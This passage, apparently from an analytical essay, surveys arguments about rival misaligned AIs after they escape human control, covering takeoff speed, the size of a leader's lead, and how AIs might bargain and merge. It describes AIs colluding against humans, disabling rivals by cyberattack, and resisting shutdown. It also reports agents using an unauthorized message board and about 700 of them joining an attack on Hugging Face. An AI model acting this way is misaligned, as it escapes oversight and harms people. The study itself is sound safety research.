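Most of the scenarios above end with one AI in charge or with a treaty that nobody can break. Some writers doubt that rival AIs would reach either outcome soon, and a few doubt they ever would. The optimists among them expect many AIs to trade, obey laws and deter each other from war, roughly as companies and countries do now. Others expect an equally long competition but fear it would gradually remove everything that doesn't help an AI compete.

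### Hanson's economy of many AIs

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case against a single winner. In a series of essays that began in 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated "foom", slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. According to *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a LessWrong post, Hanson instead expected many organizations to share ideas, AI to improve slowly everywhere, and the world economy to grow in peace. He expected the population to include software copies of human brains as well as artificial minds.

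In this scenario, no AI pulls far ahead, because good ideas spread. The AIs also have less reason to merge, because secure property rights would keep rivals from taking their resources by force, much as a merger would.

According to the post, the arrangement probably would not protect people, because keeping biological humans alive becomes a less and less profitable use of land and energy as the economy grows. Hanson answered that humans could live well off what they own if the law stops AIs from taking it. The post gives the counterexample of farming peoples, who displaced nomads by force. A commenter on *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* added that law-abiding AIs with enough power could change the law, and that people often agree to legal deals that hurt them.

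The same commenter cited an argument that much of what looks like individual human intelligence comes from access to other people's knowledge and resources. If so, a group of AIs that traded mainly with each other could together outgrow humanity, even if none of them was exceptional alone. Humans would then lose control even though the AIs stayed separate.

### Barnett on the value of compromise

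Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, responded to an essay arguing that a misaligned AI would have very strong reasons to disempower humanity. He thought the essay assumed a sudden jump from an AI that humans can easily control to one that can do whatever it likes. If AI instead improves in small steps, there could be a long period in which no AI is stronger than everyone else combined. During that time, each AI would usually gain more by compromising with humans and other AIs than by fighting them.

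Barnett argued that takeovers are risky, and that an AI strong enough to attempt one can probably find a safer way to get what it wants. It could sell its labour honestly and become far richer than any human, and would then gain very little from killing people. Barnett compared the idea to saying that Jeff Bezos should rob a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power. Another writer on LessWrong pointed out that a company run by a misaligned AI would have to defeat every other AI company and every government with its own AI, most of which would want to preserve property rights.

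Barnett also thought AIs would have a stake in the law. An AI that helps to seize human property weakens the rules that protect its own property from stronger AIs built later. Societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs have a similar reason for concern because newer models make them obsolete, and Barnett suggested that they might see humans as an earlier generation in the same series. Some legal scholars want governments to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, because many small trades would give both humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace.

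He accepted that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans can. But he saw no reason for AIs with different goals to form a single coalition against all humans when lawful trade gives them most of what they could gain that way. This argues against conspiracy more than against merger. It also complicates the idea of a long period of competition, because AIs bound by a law none of them can break have already reached a kind of settlement. Competition continues only if the law is weak enough for a strong AI to overturn later.

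His opponents thought that was likely. They expected AIs to obey human law only until nobody could punish them for breaking it. AIs strong enough to overthrow humanity could also take everything and divide it among themselves, which would give them more than a deal that left humans with most of the resources. One critic doubted that the AIs would even get rich through legal work, since companies could keep training new AIs to compete with them and drive down their wages.

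Another critic imagined AIs that obey the law only to the extent that other AIs enforce it, and that care about humans roughly as much as humans care about flies. These AIs would eventually gain more by mining a city for raw materials than by employing its inhabitants. He thought weak peoples had usually fared badly in such a position, even when the stronger side was divided and some of its members were allied with the weaker side. Barnett replied that retired people already live on pensions and investments, although nobody needs their work. If AIs benefit from stable laws, and some of those laws give humans an income, the AIs may enforce those too.

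The comparison with pensions is weaker than it looks, because young people protect the old expecting to be old themselves, but no AI expects to become human. AIs could pass a law that protected obsolete AIs and left humans out, without trusting each other any less. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same objection and expresses doubt that there would be a lasting society of AIs at all.

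Barnett was very worried that a world of many AIs could still have a world war, fought with robot armies and more advanced weapons. But he would blame such a war on the failure of institutions that keep the peace rather than on misaligned AI itself.

### McCluskey on checks and balances

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, compared two views in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). Yudkowsky claimed that superintelligences would form a coalition without humans. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit interested in advanced technology, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs would restrain each other as the branches of government do under the US constitution. McCluskey expected reality to fall between the two, could not tell which was closer, and called this "a fairly scary uncertainty". The constitution works only because politicians have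 a limited ability to collude, and AIs will have better tools for cooperation.

McCluskey expected a merger between AIs to take "some hard-to-predict amount of time", and he gave reasons why it might not be quick. In the ideal merger, the AIs read each other's code and adopt a shared utility function, a formula that ranks every possible outcome. But an AI's values probably won't exist as an explicit formula it can hand over, and its rivals may doubt that it is running the code it shows them. AIs of roughly human ability may also be poor at predicting each other, because evolution selected humans heavily for that skill and developers have little reason to select AIs for it. McCluskey wasn't sure what humans would gain from the delay, although they might have enough bargaining power to get some of their own values into the shared formula.

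Foresight also argued that a world run for a single goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. This implies that merged AIs would be less efficient than competing ones, which is a reason to expect AIs to stay separate. McCluskey thought the argument was clearly wrong as a general rule. Companies that give their employees shares come close to having one goal, profit, and if anything they plan less centrally than other companies, because they can trust their staff. A merged AI could likewise let teams with different theories compete inside it. If he is right, inefficiency would not keep AIs apart for long.

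Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might do little for people. McCluskey observed that chimpanzees don't benefit much when humans balance each other's power. He also considered the Amish, who live by their own rules inside a much stronger society. They are thriving in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, so he judged their position fairly tenuous. He thought checks and balances between AIs would at best leave humans in a precarious position.

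### Critch's production web

Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how competition could kill everyone without a war or any AI aiming to kill people. In his scenario, firms that use software to help managers run them make decisions faster, so their competitors have to use it too. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the staff in mining, construction and manufacturing. These companies, which Critch calls the production web, trade with each other until they can run without input from anyone else.

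Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its own industry. People get cheap goods and can hardly prove in court that anyone has harmed them. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they can no longer stop the factories. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen humans need.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending is always the same because slower producers lose out. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends towards the same result no matter which agent takes which step. Shutting down one company would change little, because its competitors would carry on.

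The companies in the essay have no need to merge, since each gets what it wants through trade, and the essay doesn't list obstacles to a merger. They are under pressure to produce because there are many of them. In the fastest version, three automated organizations start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. One organization expands faster than the others. To avoid a conflict, they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own sector in case of a later war.

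The rival AIs have only a truce, not a binding agreement, so they are still competing when humans die out. It's hard to see why the leader would accept the truce. If every factory built five more a day and kept running, an organization with a one-day head start would have six times as many factories as its rival, so it might do better to delay the talks.

In the discussion under the essay, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each loosen control over their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Like his argument about automated companies, the forecast is only indirect evidence about AIs that have already escaped.

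### Hendrycks on natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from evolutionary biology. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, and AIs could meet them. AIs may differ in goals and abilities, developers build new ones by copying or adjusting old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others.

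Hendrycks expected selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. AIs would benefit from helping humans only while humans had something to offer in return. He expected selection for selfishness to be strongest if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if companies or countries compete intensely. Coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it.

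He also gave reasons to expect many AIs. Abilities would probably spread step by step, different users would want different specialists, and varied groups of systems tend to make more accurate decisions than any single one. But these are reasons for variety, and McCluskey's point about companies applies here too, because a merged AI could still contain specialists.

In the most extreme case, AIs that can edit their own values would come to value only their own spread, because any other aim would be a handicap. They would end up very alike but still be rivals, since each would want more copies of itself. Long competition could therefore make a settlement harder to reach.

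Whether competition would eliminate one of an AI's aims depends on how much pursuing that aim slows the AI's growth. The sun puts out about 19 trillion times as much power as human civilization uses, so industry that started at today's level could double only about 44 times before it used all the sun's power. Suppose one AI grows at full speed for those 44 doublings and a rival grows 1% more slowly because it puts some resources toward another aim. The rival ends up about 26% smaller, which is a real loss but may not be fatal. A rival that grew 20% more slowly would end up about 450 times smaller. On these illustrative numbers, competition would eliminate aims that slow growth a lot but could leave those that slow it only slightly, unless the AIs fought a war in which a small advantage decided the outcome. This fits Christiano's view that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources.

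Selection also needs new variants, and three or four superintelligences that copy their goals exactly and guard them against change would produce few. Hendrycks's argument fits much better in a world with millions of AIs from many different makers.

### Whether the AIs would agree to stop

Critch's critics asked why such capable systems would let a harmful race continue. Christiano pointed out that an AI that really served its company's shareholders would warn them that they were about to die and ask for their help. Another participant argued that AIs that are bad at cooperating have a reason to rewrite themselves to be good at it if they see even a small chance that others will do the same.

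Critch agreed that his story describes a failure of bargaining. In his view, the AIs agree on simple aims such as production but not on complicated ones such as keeping humans safe. The boards of directors also fail to bargain with each other. Each board lets its AI stop checking in because the check-ins lose it business, though it wishes every other board would keep them.

The critics' objection is strong against the claim that competition among misaligned AIs would wear away the AIs' own goals, but weak against the claim that it would destroy the human habitat. An AI that wants to fill space with crystals has good reason to stop selection from replacing it with something that wants only to spread, and it would give up a lot for an enforced pact against that. But such a pact, like a shared speed limit, need not protect the oxygen and farmland that humans depend on.

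Hendrycks considered a pact of this kind, which he called an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Many AIs would band together to restrain any AI that sought too much power. The pact would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and AIs that no longer depended on humans might collude against them. He proposed it as a defence that people should help set up early, before the AIs are beyond control. If misaligned AIs could build one themselves, it would end the period of competition, so a long period of selection is likely only if they keep failing to build one.

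### Millidge on coalitions

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge returned to the question and noted that most people expected a single winner when OpenAI was years ahead, and that more began to expect many AIs once several companies were close together. He warned that this shift is weak evidence, because the single-winner view also predicts a close race before one AI wins.

Millidge leaned weakly towards expecting many AIs rather than one dominant AI. To pull ahead decisively, a leader would have to double its abilities in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up, but training a new model commonly takes three to six months. The leader would then have to disable its rivals quickly, most plausibly through a cyberattack on their laboratories. A leader that failed to do this might still become dominant slowly, because a larger power has more resources to grow with.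 Human empires have often run into trouble because their officials pursued their own interests, but copies of one AI might not have this problem.

Millidge thought coalitions would stop a leading AI, a view he based on multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. In these games, the weaker players see that the leader will win if they leave it alone, so they combine against it. After many rounds of diplomacy, the players usually settle into two blocs of almost equal strength, which fight for the rest of the game. Millidge thought a standoff between AIs could last indefinitely, as long as the strongest didn't grow fast enough to overtake the whole coalition against it.

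Space could make the separation permanent. Millidge expected defence to be easier than attack over very long distances, so an AI established in a distant region would be hard to remove. A power that wanted the whole universe would have to stop its rivals from launching probes for thousands or perhaps millions of years. If it failed, the AIs could stay separate, but they would have less and less to fight over as each became secure in its own region.

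The games are weak evidence for an endless standoff, because the players mostly want to win and one player's gain is usually another's loss. Misaligned AIs might care more about how much matter and energy they have than about whether they have more than their rivals. Millidge acknowledged this in a note. He thought the obvious solution was for the AIs to divide the universe according to their relative power on Earth, and he left the question of how well they could cooperate to a later essay.

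## Takeoff speed and the size of the leader's advantage

Millidge thought a leader could break away only if it doubled its abilities in much less time than its nearest rival needed to catch up. Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, one L weeks behind the other, and each doubles its ability every T weeks. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as able as the follower, so its advantage is large only if T is much shorter than L.

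The table shows this calculation for an eight-week lead. The last column gives the follower's share if the two AIs divided space in proportion to their strength, as in the earlier example of an industrial race.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 1.4 to 1 | 41% |
| 4 weeks | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 week | 256 to 1 | 0.4% |

The follower is eight weeks behind in every row. A tenfold advantage would require a lead of about a year if ability doubled every sixteen weeks, but only a little over three weeks if it doubled every week.

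### Why nobody knows which ratio is decisive

Nobody knows how much more able one AI must be than another to destroy it safely, partly because "ability" has no agreed unit. An AI that does four times as much research as its rival might find a decisive weapon, or it might only slightly improve weapons they both have. The answer also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An AI with data centres on several continents and the means to retaliate might survive against a rival ten times as able. But an AI only 1.4 times as able as its rival could destroy it if it happened to find a flaw in all the rival's computers.

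Historical comparisons are only a rough guide. Kokotajlo's 2019 post for AI Impacts used chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and that the Axis powers in 1941 rated about 300 points below everyone else combined. A commenter on one of his later posts suggested that an AI with more than half of the world's economy could probably win by brute force. That is an upper bound on the share an AI would need, and the Spanish conquests suggest that much less can sometimes be enough.

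### Kokotajlo on slow takeoff

Kokotajlo argued that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He assumed, as Christiano expected, that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more.

He first argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should have the same effect.

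A project could gain such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, because its rivals would also have the published discoveries and would lack only its secret ones. Kokotajlo expected spies and leaks to become only slightly more effective, since humans and their institutions would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

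In his example, the leading project starts a year ahead, but its lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. By his standard, a lead must be worth at least 30 years to be decisive, so a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

By early 2021, Kokotajlo had found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival discovers 30 a year, the rival is three years behind. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months, and it needs 900 to stay three years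 ahead.

He compared the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the car that starts three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. But if nine-tenths of the leader's progress comes from ideas that are open to everyone, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks. In the formula, the lead (L) then falls along with the doubling time (T). If the doubling time drops from sixteen weeks to one and the lead shrinks from eight weeks to half a week, the leader's advantage stays at only 1.4 to 1.

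Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past. He guessed that a company would probably get one if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also expected such a company to gain control of a government from within, so it would not have to defeat one in a war.

His correction applies mainly to the period before the AIs escape, when companies still publish and sell their work. Misaligned rivals would have little reason to publish, so the lead, measured in weeks, would stop shrinking, and faster growth would once again widen the gap in power. However, his reason for discounting espionage would also fail, because an AI could spy on its rivals as fast as it could do research.

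### Forethought's estimates

Even rough estimates of the speed of growth are useful because the formula is so sensitive to it. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips. The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new factories.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to quantify that loop in another Forethought paper the same year. They guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than a year. They gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in that time. If progress were three times as fast as today, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at today's pace, and if it were ten times as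 fast, the same lead would equal more than three years.

The leader's advantage depends on how far software can improve, as well as how fast. If software reaches a limit, a follower eight weeks behind reaches the same limit eight weeks later, and the software gap closes. The leader would therefore have a huge advantage for only a short time. An AI that foresaw this would have a strong reason to attack before the gap closed, or to use the time to acquire chips and factories, which a follower cannot match just by thinking of the same ideas.

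### What narrows a lead

Followers can catch up by copying. Kokotajlo noted that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints and expertise out anyway. Copying may also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that sharing improvements between organizations can make overall AI progress self-amplifying, even when no single organization's progress would be self-amplifying on its own. An AI that cut off contact with everyone else would protect its secrets but might slow its own progress.

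Stealing a model is quicker than copying ideas. A follower that stole the leader's trained model could close most of the software gap in the time it took to download it. But the model would come with its original goals, so a rival AI that ran it at full strength might be letting its enemy into its own data centre. The rival could still study the model for better methods.

Stolen software needs chips to run on, and chips take time to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, an eight-week lead would give an advantage of only 1.2 to 1 if chips alone determined power. Research also uses chips heavily. The paper cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to the final training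 of models.

Software progress can also stall on whatever AI is worst at improving. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The whole process still needs just over half as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks like this to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI starts improving the slow step as well. They also point out that better algorithms may help only if there is more computing power to run them on.

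Slow construction keeps a small lead in time from becoming a large lead in power, but it also protects an AI that already owns most of the hardware. If one AI starts with three times as many chips as its rival, and the rival's stock doubles every seven months, the rival needs about eleven months to match the leader's starting stock.

### How close the field is now

Current AI models hold the lead only briefly. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay has been about seven weeks. Companies sometimes overtake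 their own models, so a company's lead can last longer than any one model's.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

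The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier analysis put the pace at about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8 before, and found a similar speed-up in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take nearly seven months to close, rather than four. The difference probably arises because the best score rises in jumps when companies release new models.

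Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time effective computing power doubles, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as well as more chips. By a rough calculation, a rise of 14 points a year means that effective computing power doubles about every seventeen weeks. This is close to the slowest case in the table, so an eight-week lead today gives the leader about 1.4 times its rival's effective computing power. The open models' gap of 8 points corresponds to a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. If several of today's leading systems escaped at once, none would be likely to dominate the others through better software alone.

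### Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

The doubling time could fall sharply if AI progress begins to speed itself up. AI already helps to build better AI, so the dispute is over whether it helps enough for this to happen. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in the number of human researchers or chips. This is a stricter condition than full automation, because even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if each discovery made the next one harder to find.

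Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be greater than one.

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They estimate that each roughly triples every year, which gives a return of 1.
- The response of capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5 in the units they use. This is the same estimate that gives 4.5 points per doubling.
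- The response of research effort to better AI is the least certain of the three. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to be more than about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%.

They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity in practice. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over the same period.

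Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started, but that the feedback is getting stronger and might soon be enough to start one. They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would put the field further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

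The result is also sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists one estimate of tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. So the condition may already hold, or it may still be some way off.

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, while improving slowly at messier physical work. An AI with a 256-to-1 advantage in algorithm research might have a much smaller one in mining or robotics. It would then have to wait for factories to be built, or use its advantage where software matters most, for example by hacking its rivals' computers.

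### Test scores and real power

None of the leads in this field are military or economic. Epoch AI explains that the index's scale is arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model that scores 160 is not twice as powerful as one that scores 80. A specialized model can also get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The ratios of effective computing power above estimate how much more computing power it would take to train the better model, not how often that model would win a fight.

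The size of a lead also depends on the skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model trails by four months on the general index but by six to seven months in hacking, which would matter a great deal in a war between AIs. Test scores don't measure who owns the chips, power plants and weapons. An AI that came second on every test could still win if it controlled an army and the leader controlled only a few data centres.

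Test scores could just as easily understate the danger. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power during a rapid acceleration. So the close race of 2026 is good evidence of how a contest might begin, but much weaker evidence of how it would look six months later.

### Growth and the length of the contest

Fast growth in AI capability can shorten the competitive window by giving the leader so large an advantage that nobody can resist it. If the leader stayed eight weeks ahead while the doubling time fell from sixteen weeks to one, it would go from about 1.4 times as capable as its rival to 256 times as capable.

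The same growth makes promises harder to keep. When the leader's advantage is 1.4 to 1, the two AIs might agree that the follower gets 41% of space. Once the ratio reaches 256 to 1, the follower could no longer take almost any of that 41% by force, so the leader would have to give it up voluntarily. The follower therefore has a reason to attack early, which the chip shutdown in the AI Futures Project's scenario is meant to prevent. If growth is slow, the leader has less hope of an early victory, but a division that reflects today's balance of power will still roughly reflect it next year.

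## How fast rival AIs could communicate, verify promises and merge

Fast growth threatens a deal less if the rivals can complete it before the balance of power between them changes much. How long the competition lasts therefore depends partly on how long each step of a deal takes.

A full merger has five steps: the AIs open a channel, agree on shares, check each other's claims, build a joint successor and hand over their hardware. The table shows rough times for an illustrative merger, with separate rows for checking software and hardware.

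| Step | Illustrative case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Open a channel | A message travels halfway round the Earth by optical fibre | A tenth of a second |
| Agree on shares | The AIs exchange a thousand offers and replies, one pair a second | 17 minutes |
| Check software | One AI sends the other a two-terabyte copy of itself at 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| Check hardware | A thousand robots inspect ten million chips, at five minutes a chip | 35 days |
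| Build a successor | The AIs train a new model at the pace of today's companies | 3 to 6 months |
| Hand over hardware | Factories make new chips that reveal tampering, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario | Nearly a year |

The data exchanges take less than an hour in total, while the other steps take well over a year if the AIs do them one after another. The AIs could save months by adapting an existing model and keeping their current chips. But unless they trusted remote sensors, inspectors would still have to visit the buildings, so the merger could take weeks even if the AIs agreed on everything immediately.

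### Opening a channel

AIs that learned from human text would already share several languages, so they would mainly need a connection that nobody else could block. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI found one without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes METR and Redwood Research's investigation of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

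OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language page about METR's report, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. That averages about seven a minute over the week.

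The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can find each other and act together within days, but weak evidence about how rivals would bargain, because all the agents came from OpenAI. A single internal model produced most of the activity, and another OpenAI model produced roughly 5%. The agents were also working on the same kind of test and mostly wanted the same information, so they had no conflicting goals to reconcile and nothing to divide.

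### Why AIs might merge instead of trading

Two rival AIs that can communicate have to choose between trading and merging. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that could both gain by cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to haggle over terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs for as long as the merged company exists, because its owners have to supervise managers and staff who have interests of their own.

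Dai thought two AIs could merge without taking on permanent agency costs. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and property. Unlike an employee with private ambitions, the new AI would want only what they had built it to want. They would have to check it carefully during construction, but not afterward.

This seemed much easier to Dai than proving what code an existing AI is running. Both sides can watch a new AI from the start, but one that has been active for years could have altered itself or hidden copies elsewhere. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

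In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai expected AIs to coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging. Hanson had suggested preserving human legal institutions in the hope that AIs would adopt them. Dai thought this would probably be futile, because AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

He also thought that AIs that let humans shut them down or change them could hardly merge with AIs that refused human control, because the two would disagree about whether their successor should have an off switch. If merging is a large advantage, controllable AIs would tend to lose to uncontrollable ones.

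Hanson found it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and had written that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai replied that AI developers can eventually try many more kinds of mind than evolution has. Some of those minds would be much better at coordinating than humans and would have an advantage over the rest. A critic pointed out that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai said he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it was mutual.

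Another participant in these discussions thought AIs' ability to coordinate would improve gradually, and noted that current AIs cannot merge. Dai's argument doesn't require the ability to appear all at once, but how long competition lasts depends heavily on when it develops. If AIs can escape human control several years before they can merge safely, they may have to compete or rely on looser agreements in the meantime.

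### Setting the weights

If U1 and U2 are the rivals' utility functions, which give every possible outcome a score, their successor would try to get the highest possible value of

w·U1 + (1−w)·U2,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. A higher w gives the first AI's goal more influence.

The rivals set w by bargaining, and each can demand more if it would do well without a deal. One participant in a discussion of such mergers gave the example of a paperclip maximizer with a button that could destroy half of everything its rival values. The merged AI would make more paperclips because of the button, even though nobody pressed it. Another participant objected that AIs would then have a reason to build such buttons before bargaining, which could start an arms race. The reply was that the AIs could foresee the race and include its likely result in the bargain. That works only if they can estimate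 the result without running the race.

An AI might also claim to have a secret weapon but refuse to describe it, because describing it would let its rival prepare a defence. The rival could promise a larger share if a neutral checker confirmed the claim. But the checker would have to see both sides' secrets and be able to stop either from cheating afterwards. One critic thought the AIs would more or less have to build their joint successor to begin the talks.

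AIs that merge also need a common scale for their goals. If an AI multiplies all the scores it gives outcomes by 1,000, it still makes the same choices, but its goal will dominate the merged formula. One remedy is to give each AI's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1.

Even on a common scale, a weight of w doesn't mean the first AI gets a share w of the universe. Suppose each AI's score is the fraction of space it gets, and w is 0.7. If the first AI gets a fraction x, the merged score is 0.7x + 0.3(1−x), which equals 0.3 + 0.4x. This is highest when x is 1, so the successor gives everything to the first AI. If w is 0.5, every division gets the same score, so the successor has no reason to prefer any of them.

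The formula works better if each AI values additional space less the more it already has. Suppose each AI's score is the logarithm of its share. If x is the first AI's share, the successor maximizes 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln(1−x), which is highest when x is 0.7, so the first AI gets 70% of space.

One suggestion is that AIs that value every galaxy equally could bargain over a lottery. For example, the successor might have a 70% chance of starting with w = 1 and a 30% chance of starting with w = 0. An AI that cares only about its expected amount of space would value this lottery as much as a guaranteed 70% of the space.

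### A merger that breaks the rules of rationality

In standard decision theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the option's possible scores weighted by their probabilities. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) noticed that two AIs that both follow this rule might refuse to build a successor that also follows it. In his example, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes the object it wants, and 0 otherwise.

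At most one of the two AIs can succeed, and both could fail if a war ruins them or if each converts half of the universe and falls short of its target. They therefore have good reason to cooperate, and they consider creating a successor that gives equal weight to both goals.

Suppose the successor would have an 80% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and a 79% chance of reaching the staple target. With w at 0.5, paperclips have an expected score of 0.4 and staples 0.395, so the successor makes only paperclips. If the staple maximizer knows these odds in advance, it will refuse to merge, because it would get nothing.

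Both AIs might agree to a successor that tosses a fair coin and then pursues whichever target wins. The paperclip maximizer would have a 40% chance of success and the staple maximizer a 39.5% chance, which could be much better than a war. But under the merged formula, the coin toss scores only 0.3975, slightly less than pursuing paperclips without a toss. A mixture of two options can never score more than the better of them, so a successor that follows the standard rule never strictly prefers to toss a coin, and the AIs can agree only on a successor that breaks that rule.

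Changing w doesn't solve the problem. If w falls below about 0.497, the successor makes only staples. At the value of w where the two goals tie, it is indifferent between tossing a coin and not tossing one.

The AIs could toss the coin themselves and then build a successor with a single goal. That successor would be rational in the standard sense, but the AI that lost the toss would still have its own hardware and could back out. If both sides hand over their hardware before the toss, they need a successor that will honour the result.

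Different beliefs can cause the same trouble even when the AIs want the same thing. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and it costs one dollar to try a combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting separately, each will try its own, because the expected value of the contents is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the dollar's value of 2.

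A successor that averages their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from either, and try neither. Both original AIs think this is a mistake, so they refuse to merge. Critch later showed that an efficient joint machine would have to judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs and, over time, give more weight to the side whose predictions turned out better.

Dai concluded that standard decision theory was a guide for individuals and that AIs representing groups might need something broader. This matters for the length of the window because averaging two goals may not produce a successor that both sides accept. The AIs may have to design a more complicated one, but that mostly takes thinking, which AIs can do quickly.

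### Goals that nobody can read

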